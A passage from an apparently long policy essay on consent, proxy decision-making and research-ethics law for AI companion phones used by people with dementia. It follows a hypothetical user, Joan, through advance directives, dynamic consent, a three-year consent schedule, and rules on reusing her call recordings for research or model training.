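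The children also misjudged what their mothers would accept. Seven children were open to a camera, but only one mother was. Six children and three mothers were open to sensors. Whenever a pair disagreed, the child was in favour and the mother against. Three children who were already considering a camera said it would not affect privacy, while their mothers strongly opposed one because of privacy.

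The sample was tiny, and the recruiters left out women who showed signs of cognitive decline. Carers of people with dementia may more often be right to doubt that the person understands. But Berridge and Wetle also cite a study of 266 people with mild to moderate dementia, each paired with a carer. The carers consistently underestimated how much the person cared about autonomy, control, family, safety and not being a burden.

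Berridge argues that carers also underestimate the risks of monitoring because nobody tells them what the risks are. These include inaccurate data, unnecessary restrictions and less human contact. When 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease recorded their own preferences, 27 wanted to know if a technology was monitoring them, 26 wanted to stop using one that made them uncomfortable, and 25 wanted to be able to pause it. Twenty-one wanted someone to ask them again later in case their feelings changed.

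Some relatives do take a parent's privacy and wishes seriously. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, a study of only children caring for parents from afar, one participant saw no need for privacy "between relatives", but many would have put their parents' wishes first. A son in *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care* had installed a camera in his mother's room and felt uncomfortable watching her change her clothes.

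### Conflicts of interest

Alison has honest reasons to want the transcripts, which could spare her worry and help her know when to visit. But Joan would lose privacy mostly for Alison's benefit. Joan shares a fear with older people in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring*, who worried that children who knew too much would start the conversation about leaving home. One risk Berridge lists is that carers may use data to rebuke, restrict or micromanage the person. Someone other than Alison, preferably Joan, should decide whether Alison may read the calls, because Alison would be judging her own request.

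A care home's interest in AI companions is partly financial. A resident who talks to one for two hours may need less staff time, and the home can present this as an activity programme. The manager then has a reason to conclude that residents want the companion and that their families have agreed. Minnesota Statutes partly address this problem by barring the facility's agents from serving as a resident's designated representative. The Illinois General Assembly forbids a facility to access recordings without written consent. The same restrictions would make sense for AI transcripts, and a home should not get a discount for enrolling residents in programmes that use their conversations to train AI.

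Vendors usually deal with whoever signs up for the service, as Luza does. A vendor could add a box saying "I have authority to consent for the user", but Alison would probably tick it without knowing what it meant. Ticking it would give her no new authority, though it might help the company blame her later.

Minnesota's consent form for room monitoring is a better model. When a proxy signs, the form must record the source of the proxy's authority, when someone asked the resident, who was present, and that the resident did not object. A companion provider could collect the same information in a few minutes. It should also leave consent to AI training out of the purchase process, so that nobody agrees to it while setting up a phone for a parent.

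### The objection from Article 12

Some disability-rights advocates would say that better proxies are the wrong goal. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, meaning that they have rights and can make decisions that count in law. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interpreted this strictly in its *General comment No. 1* (2014). As *Legal capacity, mental capacity and supported decision-making* recounts, the committee held that deficits in mental capacity "must not be used as justification for denying legal capacity". It told governments to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making, which means helping a person make her own decision. If a serious effort fails to establish what she wants, the committee would have others act on the best interpretation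 of her will and preferences rather than on her best interests.

On this view, the provider should ask what help Joan needs, and Alison's opinion matters only as evidence of what Joan wants. Planning tools can provide some of that help. In *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks*, Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2025) worked with 15 people with mild cognitive impairment or early dementia, and their care partners, to learn who they wanted to see their technology preferences. Earlier participants had asked to share theirs more widely. A relative or doctor who has a record of these preferences has less need to guess.

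The committee's position has met with scepticism and some hostility, especially from psychiatrists (De Sabbata, 2020, *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons*). One difficulty is that support sometimes fails, as it did when the assessor explained deletion to Joan. If a supporter then writes down "yes", the supporter has made the decision for her, even if it is labelled differently on the form.

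Support in making decisions can also hide pressure. Nine of the ten adult children whom Berridge and Wetle interviewed were confident that they could talk their mothers into accepting monitoring, and one said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted." A formal proxy at least has legal duties and can be removed by a court, while informal persuasion at home may never be discovered.

De Sabbata replies that the older capacity laws also have significant shortcomings, and that the convention can help fix them in dementia care. That is a fair point, because carers often underestimate what people can understand. The United Kingdom has ratified the convention but keeps the best-interests test, and lawyers still disagree about what Article 12 requires.

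The dispute over abolishing proxy consent matters less for training than for surgery. Without proxy consent, a patient could miss an operation she needs, whereas a company would only have fewer recordings for training. Memory notes and evening calls are harder cases because Joan benefits from them. In those cases, a supporter can base decisions on what she says in the mornings and how she behaves when she answers the phone.

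### When the person disagrees with the proxy

Under Minnesota law, someone must ask the resident whether she wants monitoring before a proxy can consent. The representative must explain who could receive the recordings and that she can refuse. If she declines in words, by a visible sign or with a communication aid, no proxy can consent for her, not even a court-appointed guardian. Under Illinois law, a resident's objection also stops relatives and health care agents from consenting, but a guardian with full powers over personal matters can consent without asking her. Minnesota's rule is better for AI conversations, because leaving a recording unused will rarely harm a resident enough that a guardian needs to override her.

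Assent deserves less weight. If Joan happily picks up the phone, that supports a proxy's decision to let her keep using it, but it does not authorise training. If her proxy refuses, the refusal should stand even if she is happy to help the company.

Dissent also has a serious limit as a safeguard because people can object only to what they notice. Joan can hang up on a call she dislikes, but she won't notice when a reviewer reads the transcript next week or a training run uses it next year. A proxy's report that "she's never complained" about training is therefore almost no evidence that she accepts it. The provider has to tell her about the use and watch how she responds.

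Some carers and designers would rather avoid resistance from the wearer. *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia* (Peterson, St Louis and Flannagan, 2025) reviewed 58 studies and found that people valued devices they could conceal, partly because the wearer was then less likely to resist or remove them. One study instead planned to stop using a device if residents showed discomfort. Hiding a recorder from someone who would object to it keeps her from showing her objection but does not address it.

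How far a person's objection should bind her proxy depends on who benefits from the use. If she keeps objecting to training, research or another use that mainly helps other people, the proxy should refuse consent. When a use protects her, the proxy may sometimes have to override her objection to prevent serious harm, and should do so as narrowly as possible.

Joan plainly asked to keep her fall secret, which is dissent from family sharing. Alison cannot override that dissent by consenting, on Joan's behalf, to receive the summaries herself. If Joan seems well, the companion can urge her to see her doctor without telling her family. If she reports a blow to the head and starts slurring her words, someone must get her help at once, even if that means Alison learns about the fall, though Alison still wouldn't need to know what Joan said in other calls.

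## Consent over time: repeated, dynamic and advance consent

Joan's decision to keep using the phone was valid on the morning she made it. By evening she may have forgotten that anybody asked. Forgetting doesn't cancel a valid decision, and many healthy people also forget what they agreed to last year, but it takes away her practical chance to change her mind. Her understanding also comes and goes, so checking it at ten in the morning is a poor guide to what she will understand during a call at seven in the evening. Her dementia will worsen until she can no longer decide about the phone at any hour, and nobody can predict when that will happen.

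Researchers who follow people for months or years have tried asking for consent again at each meeting, giving participants an online page where they can change their choices, and having them write instructions in advance. Asking again depends mostly on the skill of the person who asks. The online page depends on participants' memory, and advance instructions depend on how well participants can foresee what they will want.

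### Process consent

Process consent means checking at each contact whether the person is still willing to take part. *Process Consent and Research with Older Persons Living with Dementia* (Dewing, 2008) sets out a five-part method for people whose impairment would normally rule out informed consent. The parts can overlap.

The researcher begins by asking relatives or staff for permission to approach the person, which Dewing distinguishes from proxy consent. The relatives or staff also describe what she is like when she is well, including her facial expressions. The researcher then works out whether she has legal capacity and, if not, which choices she can still make. A low test score is a reason to adapt the approach rather than exclude her. The researcher then seeks initial consent using whatever suits her, such as a few key words, pictures or objects. For a study that involved filming,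 Dewing brought the video camera so that participants could handle it.

After that, the researcher checks her willingness more than once during every visit. Someone who knows her can confirm that the researcher is reading her correctly. In the last part, support, the researcher helps her settle back into her day and tells staff about any worries, if possible after agreeing with her what to pass on.

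Throughout, the researcher should be able to say how they know the participant is consenting, what she appreciates about it, and how she would show reluctance. Dewing also wants an audit trail. The Alzheimer's Society gives similar advice and adds that after someone withdraws, it may or may not be appropriate to ask them again later.

The evidence for the method comes mostly from small studies. In *A processural consent methodology with people diagnosed with dementia*, eight people consistently said they wanted to take part, however poor their memories were. This suggests that someone can forget the last conversation and still give the same answer, but all eight could put their decisions into words. *Moving beyond 'safety' versus 'autonomy'*, a study of monitoring technology in care homes, used Dewing's method with residents, most of whom lacked the capacity to give written consent. Researchers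 surveyed for *Determining capacity of people with dementia to take part in research* still found fluctuating capacity difficult to manage, practically and ethically.

To use the method with Joan, somebody would first have to learn her signs. *Living restricted lives*, a study of care homes during the COVID-19 pandemic, used a modified version in which researchers establish how a person usually expresses consent, well-being and ill-being. Joan hums while the phone connects and tells long stories about her years at the post office. When she has had enough, she says she must get the tea on, and if that doesn't end the call, she lays the handset on the worktop. A useful record would be short: "Tuesday, 10.05, knew it was the computer, chatted for 12 minutes. Tuesday, 19.20, called it Margaret, said twice that she had to go, call ended."

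Largent, Morain and Karlawish (2026), in *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, note that a participant who walks out of an examination room may be objecting or may be agitated for another reason. They allow researchers to try to relieve her distress, but not to cajole her. If she keeps objecting, her objection should normally be decisive, and if her response stays unclear, researchers should typically not enrol her. An AI companion that answers "I must get the tea on" with another question about her childhood is cajoling her.

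When a person lacks capacity, process consent puts less weight on whether she understands the consequences and more on how taking part feels to her. Dewing says the result is not informed consent. Process consent is a reasonable way to decide whether Joan should have another chat, because what matters to her about a chat is mostly how it feels, but it cannot settle whether her chats should be used to train a model, since she will never feel the training.

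### Dynamic consent

Biobanks store blood, tissue and health records for studies that nobody has designed yet. Many rely on broad consent, a single agreement covering future research within a stated area. Dynamic consent keeps participants in touch with a study after they join, so they can review and change their choices as new projects or uses come up. They can also choose to be asked about each project separately.

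Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic consent*, describe an online interface for managing consent over time. Participants can agree to a wide range of uses, ask to hear about each study in turn, or set different rules for different kinds of research. They can change their settings at any time, choose how often researchers contact them, and see how their data has been used. They can also refuse a single study without leaving the biobank. Software attaches their choices to the data in machine-readable form, so another laboratory that receives the data also receives the limits on its use. Participants who want less involvement can still give broad consent and ignore the updates.

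The longest-running example of dynamic consent is the Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study in northern Italy, where privacy law required specific consent and fresh consent for new studies. Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022), in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, report that 13,393 adults joined between 2011 and 2018, and 99.7% of them let the study share coded data with research partners. Only 22 people changed any of their choices in those years, and the median change came 18 days after the original consent. Participants in a survey said they valued being able to change their minds, and Mascalzoni and colleagues expect more changes as the study grows. Still, only about one person in 600 used the option, and it can hardly be the main protection for someone who forgets that it exists.

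Other platforms have struggled to get people to sign up at all. Haas, Teare and colleagues (2021), in *'CTRL'*, describe an Australian web application, pronounced "control", for people taking part in genomic research. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of CTRL*, offered it to people in a study of inherited heart conditions. Of those invited in person, 15.5% registered, and of those invited by email, 11.8%, making 91 people altogether. Xiong (2024) reports how people dropped out at each step of joining another new platform:

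| Step | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Selected | 99 |
| Successfully contacted | 67 |
| Agreed to receive the platform | 59 |
| Logged on | 44 |
| Registered | 22 |

CHRIS probably did better because participants filled in the form during a visit, with an assistant beside them, while CTRL left people to register in their own time. Critics have also predicted that dynamic consent would drive participants away, but *Ethical and social reflections on the proposed European Health Data Space* reports that this did not happen in a population biobank that two of its authors worked on. *A rapid review of the benefits and challenges of dynamic consent* (Lay, Gasparini and colleagues, 2025) describes the value of investing in such systems as unclear.

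No published trial seems to have tested dynamic consent with people who have cognitive impairment. The closest evidence, from the CHRIS study, is discouraging because older participants were the least comfortable with the digital platform. The study centre let them change their choices by telephone.

### Joan and the settings page

Suppose Joan's provider builds such a page and emails her in March about a university study of how older people talk about falls. Every step of responding, and later of withdrawing, requires an ability that she is losing. She has to notice the email, remember that a company keeps her calls, find her password, read the description and decide. CTRL logs users out after ten minutes of inactivity, which is sensible security but makes it harder to use for somebody who reads slowly or takes a break. If Joan agrees and wants to withdraw in June, she must first remember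 that she agreed.

Kaye and colleagues suggest installing the interface on a device that a carer or relative uses for the participant. Alison would probably manage the page well, but she would be making the choices herself, with no more legal authority than she had before. An invitation to a study of falls might also reveal something Joan wanted to keep private.

The labels attached to the data are more promising, because Joan doesn't have to do anything once somebody has set them correctly. A provider could keep the labels and replace the page with a person who phones her in the morning, explains one use of her data and records her answer.

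### Advance research directives

An advance research directive is a person's written instructions about taking part in research, prepared while she has capacity for use after she loses it. Several countries regulate these documents and many do not, according to *Perspectives on advance research directives from individuals with mild cognitive impairment* (Gieselmann, Gather and colleagues, 2024).

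Germany gives advance research directives an unusually strong role. Since a 2016 change to its medicines law, drug research that offers no benefit to people who cannot consent may include them only if they agreed in advance and the research carries minimal risk and burden. The rule covers medicines research, so it would not apply to recordings from a companion phone. According to Largent and colleagues, research directives are not legally binding in the United States. In England, the hospital-based *Understanding Infection, Viral Exacerbation and Respiratory Symptoms at Admission-Longitudinal (UNIVERSAL) study* tells anyone advising on a patient's behalf that the patient's own advance decisions and statements take precedence.

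Few people write an advance research directive. Gieselmann and colleagues cite a study at the US National Institutes of Health in which 11% of adult inpatients had completed one, although nearly half were open to minimal-risk research that would not benefit them. Help makes a large difference. In a Canadian randomised trial, 80% of the older people who received support recorded their research preferences. It is less clear whether directives change what happens later. An American trial with 149 pairs of people with dementia and their proxies found no significant difference in enrolment, how easy the decision was, or how comfortable the proxies felt.

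Gieselmann and colleagues interviewed seven people with mild cognitive impairment and six relatives in Frankfurt. None had heard of advance research directives. Most liked the idea, mainly because they wanted to help other people, but those with the impairment found it hard to grasp. One woman did not want to commit herself to something "that later I can't stand by". A man preferred to leave the decision to his wife, since he might have been "a completely different person" when he wrote the document. Gieselmann and colleagues note that people in a similar German study stressed the importance of writing a directive early (Jongsma, Perry and colleagues, 2020, *Motivations for people with cognitive impairment to complete an advance research directive*).

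These discussions mostly concern what researchers may do to a person's body. The Frankfurt interviewers asked about questionnaires, blood samples and scans, not about recordings of private conversations. The best figures on data come from CHRIS, where all participants choose what should happen to their data and samples if they die or lose capacity. About 86% allowed research to continue, 9% wanted everything anonymised and 5% wanted it destroyed. Their choices concerned health records and samples held by a local research institute, so the figures may not apply to conversations at home that a company stores. CHRIS also covers both death and incapacity in one question, although a person who has lost capacity can still object.

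### The DECIDE II trial

A German trial is testing whether support helps people with dementia write valid advance documents. In *Project DECIDE II*, Athanasiadi, Thyrian and colleagues (2025) plan to recruit 150 people with mild to moderate dementia or a milder cognitive disorder, each with a trusted proxy if one is available. A specialist nurse visits all participants at home to plan their care, and offers one group two extra appointments. At the first, the nurse asks about the person's values and experiences of living and dying. At the second, the person decides whether to write a document and which kind. If they choose an advance directive, the nurse tests their capacity to make it.

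The trial compares the groups after six months on whether documents exist, whether they are valid, and how burdened the proxies feel. Athanasiadi and colleagues expect about half of existing advance directives to be of questionable validity. Recruitment runs until January 2027, so there are no results yet.

The documents in the trial concern medical care at the end of life, not research or data. A sister project is designing personalised chatbots to help older people and proxies think through the same choices at home. Its users will be telling a chatbot how they want to die, and they will need to know what happens to the recording, which is the same question Joan's provider faces.

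Joan could write her own directive now, with limits. She cannot authorise training in advance, because she believes the company could take everything back. She can say who should hear about her falls and, if somebody explains a particular kind of study to her, whether she would like to help university researchers with it. She may also be able to choose who should speak for her later. Largent and colleagues note that choosing a proxy often takes less ability than consenting to a study.

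### Whether an earlier self can bind a later one

Imagine that Joan, while still able to decide, leaves written permission for dementia researchers to visit and record her. Two years later she turns her face away when they arrive.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the earlier self should have authority. He reasoned that someone with advanced dementia can no longer form or revise convictions about what makes her life go well, so respecting her means following the ones she had. On this view, Joan's gift to research expresses the same convictions as her thirty years of giving blood, and one bad afternoon should not cancel it.

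The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that people cannot foresee what dementia will be like for them, and that carers should attend to the person in front of them. Dewing agrees, and warns that giving more weight to the past person treats people with dementia as inferior beings. A relative in the Frankfurt interviews said that someone with severe dementia "has a will, too", though it may differ from the will she declared years before.

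In research practice, a person's present wishes largely take priority over their earlier consent. German lawmakers stated that present preferences always come first. Dementia researchers surveyed in Australia strongly agreed, and most of the Frankfurt interviewees leaned the same way when they heard about a woman who had agreed to research and then resisted a procedure. This seems right for anything that involves Joan's cooperation, because she would bear the distress and researchers can record somebody else.

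Dworkin's argument is stronger for recordings that already exist. If Joan gave them to university researchers while she understood what that meant, and later refuses to pick up the phone, she is objecting to the phone, which need not cancel her consent to the research. If she says she doesn't want strangers listening to her, she is objecting to the use of the recordings, which should stop.

A person may also accept something she earlier refused. Suppose Joan writes that no company may train on her calls, and in year three she cheerfully tells the phone that it can have whatever it likes. Her refusal should stand, because her answer shows no understanding of training. But if she once wrote that she would never talk to a machine and now looks forward to it every morning, her family should let her talk, because she can judge whether she enjoys a conversation long after losing the ability to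 judge a data policy.

Advance permission for training has a particular weakness because Joan cannot notice her recordings being used this way, so nothing would prompt her to object. A provider should accept such permission only for recordings made while the person could still decide about training, even if they fully understood it when they gave permission.

### Delegates, expiry dates and reminders

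Joan can name somebody to receive the requests she would otherwise forget. She chooses Pat, a friend from her choir, because she doesn't want Alison reading her calls. Naming Pat on the company's form gives Pat no legal power to consent for Joan, but it allows Pat to help her answer. The company can also agree to act whenever Pat asks it to pause or refuse a use of Joan's data. Pat may fall ill or move away, so the company should ask for a second name.

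Consent can also expire. If Joan's agreement to a use lapses after a year, the use stops even if everybody has forgotten about it. Largent and colleagues think long studies don't need scheduled reassessments of capacity, and that researchers should instead watch for changes such as trouble keeping appointments. That works when researchers know their participants. A phone company may have no employees who have met Joan, so it also needs expiry dates. It could analyze her speech for signs of decline, but somebody would have to explain that use of her data to her too.

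An unanswered request should restrict the data automatically. In Xiong's figures, 77 of the 99 people selected never registered, and a researcher who took silence for permission could have used all their records. Automatic restriction will also remove some people who would gladly have helped with research, and they are likely to be the more impaired ones. Dewing objects to this exclusion, so somebody should telephone before closing the request. The restriction should cover only optional uses, so that Joan does not lose the notes that make the phone useful to her just because she missed an email.

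Reminders inside the conversation rely least on Joan's memory. At the start of a morning call, the companion can say that it is a computer, that the company keeps its calls, and that she can tell it to stop. Peterson and colleagues found that people with dementia may accept a wearable device one day and not the next, so one reminder at installation would not be enough. In the evening, though, when Joan takes the companion for Margaret from next door, learning that it is a machine might upset her. A friendly voice is also hard to refuse. The companion should therefore use reminders to inform Joan and give her a chance to refuse, and it should act on a refusal at once. A person should seek her consent to anything new.

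### A schedule for three years

Studies differ on what to do when a participant loses capacity. *Better Conversations with Primary Progressive Aphasia and other rare dementias (BCPPA plus)*, a trial of conversation training, keeps the participant in the study and asks her partner what she would have wanted. *Progressive resistance and flexibility exercises versus usual care advice*, a trial for people with broken wrists, withdraws the participant, keeps the data already collected and gathers no more. If patients recover capacity, the UNIVERSAL study asks them to decide for themselves.

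Joan's provider could combine all of these approaches. She benefits from the daily calls, so they can continue while she is content and the people responsible for her care agree. The provider should stop collecting her data for research. If she is only delirious, it should wait until the delirium passes and ask for her consent again.

The events below are invented and the intervals are a matter of judgement, since nobody has tested them.

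| Month | What triggers the check | What the provider does | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The service starts | Assesses Joan in the morning, one use at a time; records her signs of willingness, her wishes and Pat's name | Calls and memory notes on; training off; summaries for Alison off, at Joan's request |
| Any | She shows reluctance during a call | Ends the call; a person rings her if it happens three times in a week | Nothing, unless she wants a change |
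| 6 | Six months since the last check | Rings in the morning to see whether she still knows what the phone is and that it keeps notes | Calls and notes continue |
| 9 | A university asks for recordings | Explains the study to Joan, with Pat there; treats two unanswered requests as a refusal | She agrees to that study only, for one year |
| 15 | A hospital stay with delirium | Pauses every optional use, then asks Joan again once she has recovered | The study resumes if she still agrees |
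| 19 | She takes the phone for a neighbour in the mornings too | Reassesses her capacity for each current use | She can no longer decide; calls continue in her interests; research collection stops |
| 21 | Her consent to the study expires | Does not ask her or Alison to renew it | The university receives nothing more |
| 28 | She moves into a care home | Tells staff about her signs and her written wishes | Staff get no access to her calls |
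| 33 | She puts the handset down on most days for two weeks | Checks her hearing, the volume and the time of day, then tries once more | She still refuses, so the calls end |
| 36 | Three months without a call | Closes the account and follows her written wishes about the recordings | Storage ends, apart from anything the law requires |

The same events could come in a different order, or all within one winter, so most of the checks follow an event in Joan's life rather than a fixed date. Over three years, the schedule requires perhaps eight or nine conversations between Joan and a person, most of them short. A provider that cannot hold these conversations can still offer her the phone and its memory notes if somebody watches for signs that she no longer wants them, but it should leave the optional uses switched off.

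## Research ethics rules for people who cannot consent

When the university asks for Joan's recordings in month nine, it will normally need an ethics committee's approval before anyone rings her. Her phone company may be able to use the same recordings to improve its product without such approval. Whether each of them needs approval depends on what the law counts as research, and none of the main definitions mentions model training.

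### Where research begins

Many US federal departments share a set of rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The rules protect anyone a researcher studies by interacting with them or by using private information that readily identifies them. Joan's calls are private in this sense, because she talks to the phone for her own purposes and can reasonably expect that nobody will publish what she says.

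The Common Rule covers only research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates, so plenty of research that fits this definition falls outside it. A company that pays for its own study of loneliness among its customers will often need no review, while a university running the same study on a federal grant will usually need review by an institutional review board, the American name for an ethics committee.

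The law in England and Wales covers more research by private companies. Section 30 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires approval for "intrusive" research on someone who lacks capacity, meaning research that would be unlawful to carry out on a capable person without their consent. The Health Research Authority's guidance, *Mental Capacity Act*, gives interviews, observation and the processing of personal data as examples, and applies the rule outside the National Health Service (NHS) too. So a company studying loneliness among users who cannot consent may need approval in Cardiff that it would not need in Chicago. A university's own ethics committee cannot give that approval, so researchers have to apply to a committee recognised under the Act, usually an NHS one. The Act does not require approval for using data that identify nobody, or for projects that are not research.

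Another way to distinguish research from ordinary medical practice is by intention. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (2005), a doctor intends only to help the patient, while a biomedical researcher mainly intends to gain knowledge that will help patients in general. The protocol does not cover health service audits or research on archived personal data, though a committee may still review such research. It covers interviews only if they could harm someone's psychological health by causing more than slight, passing distress.

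A company that trains its model on Joan's calls wants a better product. It is not trying to help Joan in particular, and it usually isn't trying to discover anything it will share. Under the American definition, the training is therefore probably not research, however many people's calls the company uses.

Some activities are easier to classify. An engineer who listens to failed calls to find out why the volume drops is repairing a service that Joan uses. A data scientist who compares two ways of answering a distressed caller to learn what calms people with dementia is doing research, even if the provider calls it product testing. HHS notes that service programmes may include research activities, so a provider has to classify each activity separately rather than the project as a whole.

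### The conditions for including someone

For projects that do count as research, five texts set the main conditions. The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) is a statement of ethical principles for medical research, not a law. The Council of Europe's *Convention on human rights and biomedicine* (1997), or Oviedo Convention, binds the states that have ratified it. According to DRZE's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*, 29 states have done so. Germany has not, and critics there objected that the convention allows research on people who cannot consent.

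Article 31 of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) covers only drug trials, so it would not apply to a study of phone calls, but it is a useful comparison. Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)* contains similar conditions for investigations of medical devices, which could matter if a company marketed its AI companion as a medical device. The Mental Capacity Act and the Common Rule also set rules for research with people who cannot consent.

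| Text | Why this group? | Benefit and risk | Who agrees? | If the person objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of Helsinki | The condition that prevents consent is a necessary feature of the group | Likely personal benefit, or minimal risk and burden | A legal representative, plus the person's assent if she can give it | Researchers should respect it |
| Oviedo Convention, Article 17 | Research on capable people would not be as effective | Direct health benefit; exceptionally, knowledge about the condition at minimal risk and burden | A representative or legal authority, in writing | The research cannot go ahead |
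| Mental Capacity Act | The research concerns the condition, and capable people could not replace this group | Potential benefit without a disproportionate burden, or knowledge about the condition at negligible risk | Nobody; a consultee advises | Researchers must stop, unless they are protecting her from harm or pain |
| EU drug trials regulation, Article 31 | The trial concerns the condition and is essential for this group | Direct benefit that outweighs the risks, or some benefit to the group at minimal risk and burden | A legal representative | Researchers must respect an explicit refusal from someone who can assess the information |
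| Common Rule | No special test, but selection must be equitable | Risks reasonable in relation to benefits | The person or a legal representative | No specific provision |

Four of the texts closely agree that researchers may include people who cannot consent only if the research can't be done with people who can, it helps the participants directly or carries very little risk, someone has consented on their behalf, and they don't object. The Common Rule leaves much of this to the review board.

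The test of necessity is strict. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the Oviedo Convention states that using people who cannot consent must be "scientifically, the sole possibility", as it can be in research on dementia itself. A lack of volunteers who can consent is not a good enough reason, so a team cannot turn to care-home residents just because they are easy to find and have time to talk. The World Medical Association is a little more flexible and also accepts including vulnerable people when leaving them out would perpetuate or worsen their disadvantage.

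Minimal risk is hard to judge for conversations. HHS compares it with the harm and discomfort people meet in daily life or in routine examinations, and the Council of Europe gives a single blood sample from a child as an example. Analysing a person's calls does not hurt her physically, but it can harm her depending on who learns what. If Alison learns of the fall through a researcher's report, Joan could lose her home. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* addresses this more directly by requiring that research with no benefit to the participant not interfere with her privacy "in a significant way". A committee reviewing a study of calls should spend less time on whether the calls upset anyone and more on who will hear them and whether a relative could recognise a quotation in the published paper.

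American research rules have no subpart of extra protections for adults with impaired decision-making. HHS's *Final Rule Amending Subparts B, C, and D* (2024) updates the subparts for pregnant women and newborns, prisoners, and children. The main rules require "additional safeguards" for people vulnerable to pressure, including adults with impaired decision-making, but do not specify them. Ethics boards that regularly review studies involving these adults must also consider having a member who knows the group.

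HHS exempts some interview studies from the Common Rule, for example when the researcher records the answers in a way that doesn't readily identify anyone. That exemption doesn't cover interviews with children, but it doesn't exclude adults with dementia. A researcher who needs full approval to interview Joan's ten-year-old neighbour could therefore ask Joan the same questions without any approval.

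### Consultees and legal representatives

In the United States, a legally authorised representative can consent to research for someone who lacks capacity. State or local law decides who qualifies. Where no law covers the question, the Department of Health and Human Services accepts anyone whom the institution's policy would allow to consent on the person's behalf outside research, such as to treatment. The same person could therefore qualify as a representative at one hospital but not at a hospital in another state.

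In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires the researcher to look for a consultee, someone who cares for the person without pay or takes an interest in her welfare, and is willing to be consulted. The researcher gives the consultee information about the project and asks for advice on whether the person should take part and what she would probably have wanted. If no such person can help, the researcher nominates somebody who has no connection with the project. A paid carer can act only as a nominated consultee.

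The HRA explains that under this Act nobody, not even a consultee, can consent to research for an adult who lacks capacity. The researcher remains responsible for deciding whether to include Joan. But if the consultee advises that she would have refused, the researcher has to leave her out. If she is already taking part, the researcher has to withdraw her, unless stopping treatment would put her health at significant risk.

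This gives Alison a role she lacked when the company wanted permission to train its model. She can be a consultee without power of attorney, because she only has to know her mother and be willing to help. The HRA lets the researcher choose the consultee in consultation with the care team. Pat would be the better choice for a study of Joan's calls, because Joan has already chosen Pat to deal with such requests.

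The researcher has a conflict of interest because they want participants but also choose the consultee and make the final decision. Committee approval and the duty to respect a negative opinion limit this conflict, but only if the consultee understands the project. The HRA expects consultees to receive as much information as a participant with capacity would. For recordings, that should include who will listen to them, how long the team will keep them, and when it will become impossible to remove the participant's.

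### Objection and loss of capacity

In England, people who lack the capacity to consent to research don't have to explain an objection for it to count. Section 33 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* forbids researchers to do anything to which such a participant appears to object, "whether by showing signs of resistance or otherwise", except to protect the participant from harm or to relieve pain or discomfort. If participants indicate in any way that they want to leave the project, researchers must withdraw them without delay, but may continue treatment that would be dangerous to stop. Researchers must also assume that the participant's interests outweigh those of science and society.

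The EU's drug trials regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014*, sets a higher bar for what counts as a refusal. An investigator must respect an explicit refusal from someone who can form an opinion and assess the information about the trial, so turning away from a nurse might not qualify. The English rule is better for research on conversations, because losing one participant does little damage and the people who cannot assess an information sheet are the ones who most need their gestures to count.

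Section 33 also bars researchers from acting against any statement Joan has made and not withdrawn, if they know about it. Her written wish that Alison not hear about her falls would bind the university only if the phone company passed it on with the recordings.

A statement in favour of research has less force. The HRA says that consent generally does not survive the loss of capacity, so Joan cannot consent today to interviews in two years' time. Researchers can only take her wishes into account. If she joins a study and then loses capacity, the team needs approval under the Act and a consultee's advice to carry on with her. (Section 34 deals with people who lost capacity during studies that began before these rules came into force, so it has little bearing on AI companions.)

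The team may keep recordings Joan has already given in identifiable form if the research needs it and she specifically agreed that researchers could use them after she lost capacity. Broad consent to future research that she gave while she had capacity can also remain valid for a new study. Otherwise, the team can withdraw her and destroy or anonymise the recordings without seeking approval under the Act.

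### Reusing calls without asking again

Most companion recordings are first made as part of a service, and the decision to study them comes later. The World Medical Association wants researchers to obtain consent for the foreseeable reuse of identifiable data. If obtaining consent is impossible or impracticable, an ethics committee must consider and approve the reuse first.

One way American researchers can reuse calls is to ask for broad consent from the person or her representative. HHS requires them to explain what kinds of research might follow, who might do it and how long it might continue, which may be indefinitely. Unless they plan to describe each study, they must also warn that she might have refused some of them. A review board then checks that the consent covers the new study.

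A board can instead waive consent if the research carries no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and would not adversely affect people's rights and welfare. If the researchers want identifiable data, they must also show that they could not practicably do the research without the identifying details. When appropriate, they must tell people afterwards. If Joan refused a request for broad consent to store and reuse her identifiable information, a board cannot waive consent for that storage and reuse.

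The widest HHS exemption lets researchers reuse private information without consent, a waiver or a representative. It applies if the researcher records the information so that nobody can readily identify the people it describes, does not contact them and does not try to re-identify them.

The exemption for data with names removed suits statistics far better than whole conversations. Counting how many calls mention falls threatens nobody, and requiring 200 signatures would only prevent the count. But removing names also takes away Joan's power to object, because no one has to tell her about the study. And a transcript that mentions a post office, a choir and a fall on Sunday may still identify her to anyone who knows her.

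### Two proposals for the same calls

Suppose 200 people with dementia in England use Joan's companion, and 120 of them cannot decide whether to let anyone study their calls. A university wants three months of recordings to learn which replies calm distressed people, so that care staff and companion makers can use those replies. A technology company wants the same recordings to train a general chatbot that it sells to everyone.

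| Condition | Study to improve dementia care | Training a general commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns the participants' condition | Meets it | Fails: the product has nothing to do with dementia |
| Capable people could not replace them | Meets it if the study is about people at later stages; fails if the other 80 would be enough | Fails: other people's speech would serve |
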